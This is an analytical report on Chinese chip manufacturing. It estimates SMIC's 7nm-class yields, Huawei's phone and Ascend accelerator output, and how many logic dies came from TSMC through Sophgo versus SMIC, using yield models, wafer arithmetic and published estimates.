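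The Hudson Institute's *The Mate 60 Pro Proves American Export Bans Are Working* took the opposite view. It put SMIC's yield below 50% and perhaps as low as 15%, compared with 80% for TSMC using EUV, and cited a sharp fall in SMIC's operating profit as a sign of the cost. The profit figure is weak support because it covers everything SMIC makes and chip demand was soft that year. Schleich and Reinsch, in CSIS's *Contextualizing the National Security Concerns over China's Domestically Produced High-End Chip*, also mentioned a yield of 15%. They expected 7nm production to be unprofitable and unsustainable, and thought the new phone might make up only a small fraction of Huawei's shipments.

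On 19 September, a congressman told Raimondo that Huawei had "bushwhacked" her with the launch. She said it had upset her, and that the only good news was that "we don't have any evidence that they can manufacture seven nanometer at scale", according to the transcript in the House Science Committee's *Chips on the Table* (2024). By October she was calling the reports "incredibly disturbing" and asking the Senate for more enforcement tools, The Standard reported in *US seeks tighter clamp after Huawei jolt*. Alan Estevez, who ran the export-control bureau, also called the process low-yield. When a committee chairman asked him whether SMIC had broken US law by supplying Huawei, he answered "potentially, yes", according to the South China Morning Post.

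Much of this dispute was about yield, but a low yield does not rule out large volumes. One industry source told CSIS that SMIC could process 35,000 wafers a month at 14nm and 7nm combined, and that about a third of this went to 7nm. CSIS also assumed 550 Kirin dies per wafer and a price of $10,000 a wafer, about what Apple had paid TSMC for 7nm. The yield estimates then work out as follows:

| Yield | Basis | Working chips a year | Wafer cost per working chip |
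|---|---|---|---|
| 86% | defect rate from Patel and colleagues | 66 million | $21 |
| 50% | CSIS's industry sources | about 38 million | $36 |
| 15% | lowest estimate from Hudson and CSIS | 12 million | $121 |

SMIC's real price was probably higher, since it lacked TSMC's volumes. Still, CSIS cites an estimate that Apple was paying TSMC $110 for each of its 4nm phone chips in 2022. Even at the worst yield in the table, Huawei would have paid a similar sum for an older kind of chip. That is poor value, but a company can bear it in an expensive phone, especially with government backing. Doug Fuller, who studies the Chinese chip industry, had told Kirton in July that Huawei could "eat the cost", though the chips would not be competitive on price.

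### Huawei's phone sales since 2023

Huawei shipped 47.6 million phones in China in 2024 and 46.7 million in 2025, according to the research firm IDC, cited in TelecomLead's *Huawei Regains Top Spot in China Smartphone Market Amid Market Challenges*. Omdia's *Mainland China's Smartphone Market Declined 1% in 2025* (2026) gives 46.8 million for 2025 and ranks Huawei first in China for the first time in five years. IDC (2026) reported that Huawei's shipments in China grew by roughly 20% in the second quarter of 2026, while the market shrank by 4.3%.

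These totals include every Huawei phone. Nobody has published the share that runs on SMIC's 7nm-class chips, but it is probably large. Analysts close to Huawei's suppliers told CSIS in 2023 that most or all of the next year's phones would use them, and Huawei had reportedly used up its stock of TSMC-made 7nm chips by late 2022. Huawei has since followed the Kirin 9000S with the 9010 and 9020 on N+2 and the 9030 on N+3. Chu's *Chinese tech giant Huawei unveils Mate 90 series smartphones* (2026), published in the state-run Global Times, lists three different Kirin chips across the latest range.

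Sales on this scale make the lowest yield estimates hard to believe, at least for 2024. If all the phones Huawei sold in China that year had used SMIC chips, SMIC would have needed about 48,000 wafers a month at a 15% yield. CSIS's sources expected its capacity to reach only about 50,000 by the end of the year, and 14nm customers needed some of that. Even if only half the phones had used SMIC chips, the company would have needed about twice its reported 7nm capacity for 2023.

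The forecasts of small volumes were therefore wrong. Raimondo's statement may have been accurate when she made it, three weeks after the launch of a single phone, but it misled anyone who took it to mean that SMIC could not produce 7nm chips by the tens of millions. Some optimists also overestimated sales. The same analysts had reported that Huawei expected to sell 60 million phones in 2024, but it would have needed to sell more than 12 million outside China to reach that number.

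The case that the controls were working was stronger on quality. Thea Kendler, a senior Commerce official, told Congress that the phone's chip had "poorer performance than what they had years ago", as van Gerven reported in *Official*. The chip could perform worse and still merit Patel and colleagues' praise for its design, because Huawei's last TSMC chip had used a denser process. Huawei has not caught up since, even with the Kirin 9030. It also ships fewer phones than in 2019, when it shipped 240.6 million worldwide, but chips explain only part of the fall because Huawei has since sold its Honor brand and lost Google's apps.

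Patel and colleagues were right that SMIC could produce in volume, but they expected its process to advance faster than it has. They forecast a "true 5nm" Huawei chip in 2025 or 2026 if restrictions stayed the same, and described such a process as having more than 130 million transistors per square millimetre. SMIC's N+3 process arrived on time but with about 113 million. Washington tightened its rules after they wrote, which may account for some of the shortfall.

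### From phones to accelerators

Two days before the Mate 60 went on sale, the chairman of iFlytek, a large Chinese AI company, told a conference that Huawei's AI chips now matched Nvidia's A100, the model before the H100. CSIS considered this the more important disclosure of the week, although it was a customer's claim and not a measurement. The phone gave the claim some support by showing that HiSilicon could still design a complex chip and that SMIC could produce logic and SRAM together at 7nm, the node TSMC uses for the A100. SMIC later made the Ascend 910B on 7nm-class processes too, and SemiAnalysis reports that Huawei has run tens of thousands of wafers of its main compute die.

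AI accelerators are harder to manufacture than phone chips, partly because their dies are much larger. CSIS notes that AI chip designers usually adopt a new process about two years after phone makers, once defects have become rarer. Heat also matters more for accelerators. An inefficient phone chip drains the battery sooner or runs more slowly, but a data centre with thousands of inefficient accelerators has to pay for the extra electricity and cooling they all need.

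A phone also doesn't need HBM. The memory in the Kirin 9030's package is ordinary phone memory, stacked above the processor, and STEEL Team and colleagues found no silicon interposer beneath it. Selling such phones, in any number, would not show that China can make HBM or join it to a large logic die.

Some early estimates did not account for these differences. Patel and colleagues calculated that 30,000 wafers a month, at a 50% yield, could supply more than 10 million dies a year of the kind in Nvidia's H100. CSIS estimated perhaps 10 million AI chips a year from 35,000 wafers a month. Epoch AI's estimate for 2025 is far lower, at 800,000 Ascends, even with TSMC's dies included. The 2023 figures were for what SMIC could make if it used an entire 7nm plant for AI chips, but Huawei wanted many of those wafers for phones. At 550 dies a wafer and a 50% yield, the chips for 47 million phones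 a year would take about 14,000 wafers a month.

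## How many good chips does each wafer yield?

SMIC can get more than 300 working phone processors from one wafer, but perhaps only 14 to 32 working dies for Huawei's Ascend 910C. The Ascend dies are larger, so fewer fit on a wafer and a smaller share of them work. SMIC doesn't publish its yields, so outsiders estimate them from leaks and a simple model of how yield falls as dies get larger.

### Defects and die size

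A stray particle or a broken wire can ruin a die. If such defects land on the wafer at random, the share of dies that escape them all is:

Y = exp(−D × A)

Y is the yield, D is the average number of fatal defects per square centimetre, and A is the die's area in square centimetres. Doubling the area squares the yield, because both halves of the larger die have to be free of fatal defects. If 50% of dies of one size work, 25% of dies twice as large will.

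Epoch AI applies this model to the Kirin 9020, a 137-square-millimetre phone processor that SMIC makes on its N+2 process. If 70% of these chips work, then:

D = −ln(0.70) ÷ 1.37 ≈ 0.26 defects per square centimetre

At that defect density, only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies would work. The same calculation gives about 18% for the 910C's 665-square-millimetre dies and 35% for the dies in the newer Ascend 950, which are about 400 square millimetres each.

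The next step is to count how many dies fit on a wafer. A 300 mm wafer has room for 106 dies of the 910C's size by area alone, but many of those would hang over the edge. A standard approximation subtracts them, with A now in square millimetres:

candidate dies ≈ π × 150² ÷ A − π × 300 ÷ √(2 × A)

For the 910C this leaves about 80. The full results, which illustrate the model and are not measurements of SMIC's output, are:

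| Chip | Die area | Candidate dies per wafer | Yield | Good dies | Dies per package | Packages per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirin 9020 | 137 mm² | 459 | 70% (assumed) | 321 | 1 | 321 |
| Ascend 950 | 400 mm² | 143 | 35% | 50 | 2 | 25 |
| Ascend 910C | 665 mm² | 80 | 18% | 14 | 2 | 7 |

These package counts don't account for packaging failures. Epoch AI assumes in its production model that 80% of packages work, which would cut the totals to about 20 for the 950 and fewer than six for the 910C.

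Everything in the table depends on the 70% yield for the phone chip, which Epoch AI assumed as an example. The model also underestimates the yield of large dies, because real defects tend to cluster, and several defects on one die ruin only that die. A common refinement, the negative binomial model, accounts for this. With moderate clustering and the same 70% for the phone chip, it gives a yield of about 26% for the 910C die instead of 18%.

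The model leaves out other problems that lower yield. Some dies have no defect but run too slowly or use too much power. A misaligned cut or via can ruin the same spot on many dies, which is a particular risk with SMIC's multi-patterning.

The 950's row is the least certain because Epoch AI expects its compute dies to use N+3. As STEEL Team and colleagues note, N+3 is more sensitive to alignment errors than N+2, so its defect density could well be higher than 0.26, at least at first.

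### The reported yields

In November 2024, Reuters' sources said the 910C's yield was 20% and the older, single-die 910B's was 50%, according to Trivium China's *Huawei plans to push Ascend 910C into mass production in 2025* (2024). Three months later, the Financial Times, citing two unnamed people, reported that the yield of Huawei's latest AI chips had reached nearly 40%, up from 20% about a year earlier. The newspaper said the improvement had made the Ascend line profitable for the first time and that Huawei was aiming for a 60% yield, according to Tsai and Li's *Huawei Ascend 910C reportedly hits 40% yield, turns profitable*.

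Bank analysts were less optimistic. Vijay Rakesh of Mizuho Securities estimated the 910C's yield at around 30% in May 2025, TechNode reported. Morgan Stanley expected SMIC's yield on AI chips to be 30% at the end of that year, according to Wccftech's *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC's Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%*. Late in 2025, Bloomberg reported a yield of roughly 20% for the largest dies of Cambricon, another Chinese AI chip designer. SMIC makes those chips on N+2 as well, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*.

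For comparison, Benzinga cites an estimate of 60% for TSMC's production of Nvidia's H100, which has a larger die than the 910C.

The defect model can turn each reported 910C yield into a defect density, if the report refers to single dies. It then shows what the same density would mean for smaller chips:

| Reported 910C yield | Implied defects per cm² | Yield of a 137 mm² phone chip | Yield of a 400 mm² die |
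|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (Reuters, 2024) | 0.24 | 72% | 38% |
| 30% (Mizuho, 2025) | 0.18 | 78% | 48% |
| 40% (Financial Times, 2025) | 0.14 | 83% | 58% |
| 60% (Huawei's target) | 0.08 | 90% | 74% |

Epoch AI's assumed 70% yield for the phone chip implies a 910C yield close to the oldest and lowest one reported. If the Financial Times was right, SMIC's yield was already much higher by early 2025, and a wafer would give 32 good 910C dies instead of 14.

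The 40% yield also implies a defect density of 0.14, the same figure that SemiAnalysis's sources in China gave for the Mate 60's processor in 2023. If SMIC had already reached that density on N+2 in 2023, random defects alone should have left the 910C with a yield of about 39% from the start, but the Financial Times put it at 20% in early 2024. Either the first 910Cs failed for other reasons, such as speed or packaging, or at least one of the figures is wrong.

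The newest assessments, from 2026, give no yield percentages. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) argues that N+3 won't be viable for data-centre chips, because the limits of DUV and the newness of the process will keep yields low on such large dies. Two months later, TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) said that smaller dies joined by advanced packaging could, by contrast, reach reasonable yields and large volumes.

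Leaked yield figures for SMIC's 5nm-class process vary even more. One press report reposted on SemiWiki gave an expected yield of around 30%. Wccftech covered a rumour of 60% to 70%, which another leaker said was made up.

### Why the figures differ

Some of the reported yields probably measure different things. The 910C joins two dies of the kind used in the 910B, so if Reuters' figures were both die yields, they should have been similar. The difference makes more sense if the 20% is for the whole package. If each die has a 50% chance of working, both dies in a pair work 25% of the time, and an 80% packaging yield reduces that to 20%. The match may be a coincidence, since a manufacturer would normally test dies and discard the bad ones before joining them. Still, it shows how the same production line could have a decent die yield and a very low package yield.

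A package yield might also be a poor measure of SMIC's manufacturing, since many 910Cs contained TSMC dies. If Huawei's sources were counting finished 910Cs, some of the improvement to 40% could have come from better packaging of TSMC dies.

Chipmakers can also sell dies with defects. An accelerator contains many copies of the same processing core, so the maker can switch off a faulty one and sell the chip as a slower model, or design every chip with a few spares. Nvidia's standard H100 uses 132 of its 144 processing blocks. If cores filled half of a 910C die and Huawei could tolerate one defect among them, the share of usable dies would rise from 18% to 33% at the same defect rate of 0.26 per square centimetre. Two sources could therefore report different yields and both be right, if one counts only perfect dies and the other counts every saleable die.

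Yield also depends on how long a chip has been in production. It usually starts low and rises as engineers find the causes of failure, so yield in a chip's first months is a poor predictor of yield in its second year. This may partly explain Cambricon's low yield on a process that Huawei had used for longer. Cambricon's dies may also be larger or have fewer spare cores.

The sources have their own interests. People close to Huawei have reason to reassure customers that chips are coming. Analysts also revise their views. Morgan Stanley cited the 30% yield, then upgraded SMIC's shares in October 2025, partly because it expected yields to rise (*Morgan Stanley upgrades SMIC on rising demand for China-made AI chips*, 2025). In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) call for tighter controls on HBM, and their case is stronger if SMIC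 has logic dies to spare. They describe their yield assumptions as conservative.

A reasonable estimate of the 910C die's yield in 2025 is perhaps 20% to 40%, and possibly higher if it includes dies that Huawei could sell with some cores switched off. The improvement in yield is clearer than the exact figure, since most of the reports describe or forecast improvement. According to another report, on SemiWiki, Huawei had raised production since mid-2025 by working with SMIC on 7nm yields.

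### Smaller dies in the Ascend 950

Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably gave the Ascend 950 smaller dies than the 910C to improve its yield. Huawei could use large dies when many of them came from TSMC, but the 950 depends much more on SMIC.

This choice looks sensible in the model. At 0.26 defects per square centimetre, Huawei would get enough dies from each wafer for 25 packages instead of seven. Even if N+3 had twice the defect density of N+2, a wafer would yield slightly more 950s than 910Cs. The relative advantage shrinks as a process matures. At 0.14 defects per square centimetre on both processes, each wafer would yield enough dies for 41 packages instead of 16.

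But each 950 is slower than a 910C. It has 40% less logic silicon, and the denser process makes up for only part of that. Epoch AI notes that Huawei also used some of the smaller area to make the chip easier to program. The 950 has about half the peak processing power of an H100 in 8-bit arithmetic, which the 910C doesn't support. In 16-bit arithmetic, the 910C reaches up to 800 trillion operations a second, according to TechNode, or about 0.8 of an H100. By these ratios, a customer would need about 160 Ascend 950s to match the peak power of 100 910Cs.

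Huawei still comes out ahead per wafer. Before packaging losses, the two chips compare as follows:

| Defects per cm² | H100-equivalents per wafer, 910C | H100-equivalents per wafer, 950 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.26 | about 6 | about 13 |
| 0.14 | about 13 | about 21 |

Huawei needs 60% more 950 packages to match the 910C's total computing power, which adds work in packaging and in the data centre because each package needs its own interposer, memory and network connections. Packaging was already a problem for Huawei, and SemiWiki reports that joining the 910C's two dies proved difficult. The 950 may be no simpler to assemble, since a purported photograph of one version appears to show extra input/output dies beside the two compute dies. When a package fails, Huawei loses the good dies inside it and possibly the memory as well.

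Small dies also make it harder to make the next generations faster. Huawei plans to double its accelerators' performance with the Ascend 960 and again with the 970, due in 2028. Epoch AI expects the 960 to stay on N+3 and the 970 to gain only about 20% in transistor density from N+4. Most of the improvement would therefore have to come from larger dies or more dies per package. Larger dies would bring back the yield problem that Huawei has just reduced, and adding dies would increase the number of parts in each package that could fail.

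Yield is also one reason to try LogicFolding on phones first. In Epoch AI's example, if Huawei bonded dies without testing them, about half of the two-layer Kirin stacks would work, but only about 1% of stacks made from 800-square-millimetre dies would. Testing the dies before bonding would avoid most of that waste, although the bonding itself can fail.

### From wafers to dies

Yield and die size turn a factory's capacity into potential output:

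good dies per month = wafer starts per month × candidate dies per wafer × yield

Patel and colleagues write that SMIC would need "at most 20k wafers per month" to make "millions of Ascend die per month". But at 80 candidate dies per wafer, 20,000 wafers would yield only 1.6 million dies a month even if every die worked, which is less than the "millions" they describe.

The claim makes sense if "per month" is a slip for "per year":

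| Yield | Good dies per month from 20,000 wafers | Good dies per year |
|---|---|---|
| 18% | about 280,000 | 3.4 million |
| 40% | 640,000 | 7.7 million |
| 100% | 1.6 million | 19.2 million |

The rest of Patel and colleagues' analysis supports this reading. They say that SMIC could make "tens of millions per year" if it devoted all of its advanced capacity to Ascend. They estimate that capacity will be 45,000 wafers a month or more by the end of 2025. At a 40% yield, 45,000 wafers a month would give about 17 million dies a year. 3DTested's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs* also takes the 20,000-wafer claim to mean several million chips a year.

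The 3DTested article has a similar problem. It attributes to SemiAnalysis a forecast of more than 5 million Ascend dies in the last quarter of 2026, using half of SMIC's output at a yield below 50%. Half of the 60,000 wafers a month forecast for 2026 would hold 7.2 million candidate dies over three months, so 5 million good ones would require a yield of nearly 70%.

Huawei's own target for 2026 was more modest, at up to 1.6 million dies, including those already in stock, according to a 2025 Bloomberg report cited in IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*. Even if SMIC had to make all of them new at the 910C's die size, it would need only about 4,200 wafers a month at a 40% yield, or 9,400 at 18%.

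Low yields don't by themselves prevent Huawei from making over a million dies a year, but they mean each die uses more of the wafer capacity that SMIC could devote to other chips. At the model's 18% yield, a wafer gives either seven 910Cs or 321 phone processors. Patel and colleagues say that SMIC gave Ascend a relatively small share of its capacity because phone chips made better business sense. It is also uncertain how much capacity SMIC could spare. Morgan Stanley estimated that SMIC could produce only 22,000 wafers a month at 7nm and below in 2025, about half of SemiAnalysis's figure, and Huawei's phones alone may need around 14,000.

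The formula also leaves out time. JP Morgan analysts cited by 3DTested think that SMIC takes about six months to process a wafer, roughly twice as long as TSMC takes at 7nm, and that packaging and assembly take another two months. Engineers therefore wait longer to learn whether a change has improved the yield. The delay also affects annual totals, because a wafer that SMIC starts in May won't yield finished accelerators until the following January.

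## How many Ascend chips has Huawei made, and who made the dies?

Huawei shipped about half a million Ascend accelerators in 2024 and probably between 500,000 and 800,000 in 2025. TSMC, not SMIC, seems to have made most of the logic dies inside them. Huawei got those dies through an intermediary and can't use them in its next accelerator, the Ascend 950. The 950 is therefore a better measure of what SMIC can do than any earlier Ascend chip.

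### From the 910 to the 950

Huawei launched the original Ascend 910 in August 2019, when TSMC could still supply it. TSMC made the chip's compute die on N7+, a 7nm process that uses EUV for a few layers. *Huawei's homegrown AI chip examined*, from Tom's Hardware, describes photographs of the bare silicon, which show 32 AI cores on a die of 456 square millimetres.

The 910B followed in 2023, after Huawei had lost access to TSMC. Its die is 46% larger than its predecessor's, at 665 square millimetres, but has only 25 cores. Tom's Hardware thought the most likely reason was a less dense manufacturing process, and reported that SMIC was believed to have made the die on its N+1 process. TSMC turned out to have also made 910B dies, so an Ascend chip's model number doesn't show which company made its die.

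The 910C, which joins two of these dies, was Huawei's main accelerator in 2025, but the company struggled to deliver it for much of that year.

In *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu (2025), announced the 950 and two successors, the 960 and 970. The 950 has two new, smaller compute dies and comes in two versions. The 950PR is mainly for inference (running a trained model), especially processing the prompt. The 950DT has faster memory and is the version Huawei offers for training.

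| Model | Volume production | Compute dies per package | Area of each die | Who made the dies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 910 | from 2019 | 1 | 456 mm² | TSMC |
| 910B | from 2023 | 1 | 665 mm² | SMIC and TSMC |
| 910C | 2025 | 2 | 665 mm² | TSMC and SMIC |
| 950PR | early 2026 | 2 | about 400 mm² | probably SMIC |
| 950DT | late 2026 or early 2027 | 2 | about 400 mm² | probably SMIC |

Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, reports that Huawei has brought the planned release of the Ascend 960's training version forward by three quarters, to the first quarter of 2027.

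### Estimates for 2024 and 2025

Huawei doesn't publish its Ascend shipments. The lowest outside figure for 2025 came from Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the US export-control bureau, who told a House subcommittee in June that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year. Mizuho's analysts had put the number at about 700,000.

In September 2025, people familiar with Huawei's plans told Bloomberg that the company would have up to a million dies for that year, including those in stock (Gulf News, *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*, 2025). They said it was offering customers 200,000 packaged 910Cs and keeping about 100,000 more for its own cloud business and possibly some state-linked projects.

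| Estimate | Year | Number | What it counts | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | 2024 | 507,000 | packages, mostly 910Bs | supply-chain model |
| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | 2025 | 805,000 | packages, including 653,000 910Cs | supply-chain model |
| Kessler, June 2025 | 2025 | at most 200,000 | "chips", not defined further | US government assessment |
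| Mizuho, May 2025 | 2025 | about 700,000 | packages | analysts' estimate |
| Gulf News, September 2025 | 2025 | up to 1 million | dies, including stock | Bloomberg's unnamed sources |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 2025 | 800,000 | packages | supply-chain model |

Three of the package counts are similar, but the die counts are further apart. Of Patel and colleagues' 805,000 packages, 653,000 are Ascend 910Cs, which have two dies each. If the other 152,000 Ascends have one die each, the total is about 1.46 million dies.

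Bloomberg's sources implied a different mix. Their 300,000 910Cs would use 600,000 of the million dies and leave at most 400,000 for single-die chips, for a total of at most 700,000 packages. The two estimates differ by 15% in packages but by nearly half in dies, mostly because they differ on how many 910Cs Huawei assembled. Epoch AI's calculations include about 610,000 910Cs for late 2024 and 2025 together, which is closer to SemiAnalysis's figure.

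Bloomberg's figure could also mean fewer than 700,000 accelerators. If those million dies still had to go through packaging, and 80% of packages worked, Huawei would have finished about 300,000 910Cs and 200,000 single-die chips. That total of 500,000 is the lower end of a reasonable range for 2025, and the SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI models give the upper end.

Kessler's figure of 200,000 is far outside this range. Patel and colleagues said it was well off, arguing that SMIC could make more than a million dies with a single-digit percentage of its advanced capacity. But they were describing what SMIC could do from early 2026, while Kessler was talking about 2025. He also didn't say whether he was counting dies from TSMC. His figure matches the number of 910Cs that Huawei was offering to outside customers, which may be a coincidence.

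Huawei's own disclosures set a minimum for how many chips it has made. Huawei (2025) said in September 2025 that it had shipped more than 300 Atlas 900 A3 SuperPoDs that year. Each system links up to 384 910Cs into one computer, so 300 full-size systems would hold about 115,000. A year later Xu put the total at more than 1,000 systems, according to Wallstreetcn's transcript of his session with reporters, *华为徐直军：昇腾中国市场份额已超英伟达，中国芯片自主化是必然之路*. If all of them were full size, they would hold at least 384,000 910Cs.

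The minimum total of 384,000 by September 2026 excludes 910Cs sold in smaller servers, so it is compatible with either 300,000 or 653,000 in 2025. It is also compatible with Kessler's figure, since Huawei could have delivered the rest in 2026. Huawei was still delivering 910Cs at a good pace, adding about 700 systems, or up to 270,000 accelerators, between the two announcements.

### Estimates for 2026

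Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million accelerators in 2026. The Wall Street Journal reported the same number as Huawei's own expectation. In September 2025, Bloomberg's sources gave a much lower target for 2026 of 600,000 910Cs and 100,000 of a new four-die chip, or up to 1.6 million dies in total.

Those two forecasts look incompatible until they are split by model:

| Model | Packages, Epoch AI | Compute dies | Packages, Gulf News | Dies |
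|---|---|---|---|---|
| 910C | 430,000 | 860,000 | 600,000 | 1.2 million |
| 950DT | 320,000 | 640,000 | 100,000 | 400,000 |
| 950PR | 750,000 | 1.5 million | none given | none given |
| Total | 1.5 million | 3 million | 700,000 | 1.6 million |

The industry at first called the four-die chip the 910D, and Bloomberg linked it to the 950DT, which Huawei planned for late 2026. The 950 has only two compute dies, so the other two dies may be the input/output dies that a photograph of the 950PR seems to show.

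Without the 950PR, Epoch AI's estimate is 750,000 packages and 1.5 million dies, very close to Bloomberg's. So almost all of the difference between the two estimates comes from the 950PR, which the Bloomberg report left out.

That makes the 950PR's actual output important, but the evidence for it is weak. Epoch AI took its figure of 750,000 from a press report of what Huawei planned to ship, and the Wall Street Journal's 1.5 million was also a plan. Epoch AI's total agrees with the Journal's but doesn't independently confirm it, because both rest at least partly on Huawei's plans.

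In September 2026, however, Xu told reporters that the volume of 950PRs on the market was "not large". He said that systems built on the 950DT were still in testing, with volume supply due at the end of the year or early in 2027. He may have meant that the volume of 950PRs was small compared with demand. But if Huawei were on course for 750,000, it would probably have sold several hundred thousand by then, and "not large" doesn't describe that many chips well.

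The 950DT schedule also leaves Huawei little time to deliver 320,000 of them before January. Epoch AI's estimate is for production, so chips made in 2026 would count even if they reached customers later. But a total of 1.5 million now looks like the optimistic case. If Huawei made half of the planned 950PRs and 950DTs, with 910C output unchanged, the total would be about 965,000.

Patel and colleagues had been more pessimistic, forecasting in 2025 that Huawei would make fewer than a million Ascends in 2026 unless it got more foreign memory. But their forecast was for 910Cs, and the 950PR probably doesn't use the kind of memory that was in short supply.

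### The dies from TSMC

TSMC stopped shipping to Huawei in September 2020, but Huawei later got TSMC dies through Sophgo, a Chinese chip company. Epoch AI describes Sophgo as a shell company and estimates that Huawei bought about $500 million of 7nm wafers this way in 2024. Patel and colleagues estimate that the purchases yielded more than 2.9 million Ascend dies, which Huawei could use in either the 910B or the 910C.

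The figures of $500 million and 2.9 million dies are roughly consistent. At $10,000 a wafer, about what Apple had paid TSMC for 7nm, $500 million would buy 50,000 wafers. Each wafer has room for about 80 dies of this size, or 4 million in all. TSMC would need a yield of about 73% to get 2.9 million good dies, which is high for such a large die but believable for a process it had been running since 2018. If the 2.9 million includes faulty dies, Huawei could use fewer.

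The arrangement became public in October 2024, when TechInsights took apart a 910B and found a die made by TSMC. TSMC reported the discovery to the US Commerce Department. Reuters then reported that TSMC had stopped supplying Sophgo after a chip it had made for Sophgo matched the one in the 910B. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei.

In November 2024, the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop shipping AI chips made at 7nm or below to Chinese customers. Two months later, the department put Sophgo on the Entity List. In April 2025, Reuters reported that TSMC might have to pay a penalty of $1 billion or more. US rules allow a penalty of up to twice the value of the illegal transactions, so a $1 billion penalty is also consistent with an estimate that the wafers were worth about $500 million.

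Huawei had a large stock of dies when the supply ended. The 2.9 million dies would be enough for 2.9 million 910Bs or 1.45 million 910Cs if none were lost in packaging. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected the stock to run out by about June 2026. Epoch AI also thinks Huawei used much of its foreign stock in 2025 and will finish it in 2026.

910Cs appear to have become scarce soon after that date. *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* (Liang, 2026) reported in August 2026 that none were left to buy. The dies may have run out, but strong demand or a memory shortage could also explain this.

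Huawei may have had other routes to TSMC besides Sophgo. Patel and colleagues believe that in 2025 it was still using shell companies to have TSMC make its network switch chips and its 5nm data-centre CPU. Ascend systems can't run without these chips, which would otherwise have taken up wafers at SMIC. They don't add to the Ascend count because they aren't accelerators.

### The 910C teardown

In October 2025, TechInsights announced that it had examined several 910Cs and found TSMC dies and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) said only that the parts were in "at least some" of Huawei's leading processors.

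A handful of samples can prove that Huawei used TSMC dies, but not how often. Suppose analysts picked three 910Cs at random and found TSMC dies in all of them. Even if only half of all 910Cs contained TSMC dies, this would happen one time in eight. The chance drops below one in twenty only if TSMC's share is below about 37%. Three matching samples would therefore be good evidence against a small TSMC share, but they couldn't show whether it was half or nearly all.

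Real samples are also not random. A research firm examines whatever chips it can buy, and several chips from one seller may come from the same batch. Huawei may have used up its TSMC dies before moving to SMIC's, in which case chips from early in the year would overstate TSMC's share for the full year. It could also have sent dies from the two foundries to different customers.

Still, the teardown shows that SMIC had not yet taken over all production of the 910C's dies. It is stronger evidence than the production models because it identifies a die from physical features, whereas the models depend on assumptions about yields and stocks.

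### How much of the logic was Chinese?

SMIC's share of the dies can be roughly estimated from the production estimates and the size of the TSMC stock. By SemiAnalysis's figures, Huawei's 2025 accelerators contained about 1.46 million dies. The 507,000 accelerators from 2024 contained 507,000 dies if all were single-die 910Bs, or about 760,000 if nearly half were two-die 910Cs. Finished accelerators from the two years therefore contained about 2 million to 2.2 million dies.

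Some dies are lost in packaging. With a packaging yield of 80%, Huawei would have used about 2.5 million to 2.8 million dies, so 2.6 million is a convenient middle figure. TSMC's 2.9 million would have covered all of that. SMIC's contribution therefore depends on how many TSMC dies Huawei still had at the end of 2025:

| TSMC dies left at the end of 2025 | TSMC dies used in 2024–2025 | SMIC dies used in 2024–2025 | SMIC's share |
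|---|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | 2.6 million | none | 0% |
| 900,000 | 2 million | 600,000 | 23% |
| 1.5 million | 1.4 million | 1.2 million | 46% |

The middle row best fits SemiAnalysis's forecast that the stock would run out in June. At the 2025 rate, Huawei would need about 900,000 dies for production from January through June. If SMIC was also supplying dies in those months, a smaller stock of TSMC dies would have lasted until June, so SMIC's share in 2024 and 2025 would have been smaller.

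On these numbers, SMIC probably made about a quarter of the logic dies in the accelerators of 2024 and 2025, though the share could be anywhere from almost none to about half. It would be higher if many of the 2.9 million dies were faulty, and lower if Bloomberg's die count for 2025 is more accurate than SemiAnalysis's.

One statement by Patel and colleagues points the other way. They expected SMIC to produce a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs in 2025, though Huawei lacked the memory to finish them all. Taken literally, this means SMIC alone would produce about 2.5 million dies in one year, far more than Huawei used.

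The 1.5 million they attribute to SMIC alone is hard to reconcile with the rest of their analysis. They say that Huawei would have made only 1.175 million accelerators in 2025 even with enough memory for every die, and that its output in 2024 and 2025 would have been much lower without the TSMC dies. The 1.5 million may include dies from both foundries. Alternatively, SMIC may have made many dies that ended up in storage, in which case its production was much larger than its share of finished chips suggests.

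In the middle row of the calculation, SMIC's 600,000 dies would be enough for about 240,000 910Cs over two years, after packaging losses. Kessler's estimate of "at most 200,000" for 2025 would therefore be about right if he was counting only what Huawei could make without TSMC, but much too low if he was counting everything Huawei could ship.

### Why the 950 is a test of SMIC

Huawei can't use its old TSMC dies in the 950, because the new chip has a different, smaller design. TSMC had stopped supplying Sophgo more than a year before the 950PR went into mass production in the first quarter of 2026. Unless Huawei has found another way to get dies from TSMC, every compute die in a 950 has to come from a Chinese plant.

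Epoch AI expects that plant to be SMIC's, an inference from the design and the timing that a teardown could confirm. A teardown could also show who makes the smaller input/output dies, which would be easier to buy abroad because they do little of the computing.

SMIC would not need an enormous number of wafers. Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 includes a total of 1.07 million 950s across both versions, which need about 2.7 million good compute dies at an 80% packaging yield. If 35% of the dies on each wafer work, SMIC would have to start about 4,500 wafers a month. If N+3 has twice the defect density of N+2, it would have to start about 12,500.

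If Morgan Stanley is right that SMIC could make only 22,000 advanced wafers a month in 2025, and Huawei's phones need about 14,000, the remaining 8,000 or so would easily cover the first of those two cases but not the second. With the 60,000 wafers a month that SemiAnalysis forecast for 2026, SMIC could manage either. All these figures combine SMIC's advanced processes, so its capacity for N+3 alone must be smaller.

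If production takes about eight months, the 950s that Huawei completes in 2026 come mostly from wafers that SMIC started between May 2025 and April 2026. Shipments could therefore be low in 2026 even if SMIC greatly increased wafer starts after April, because the additional chips would not reach customers until 2027.

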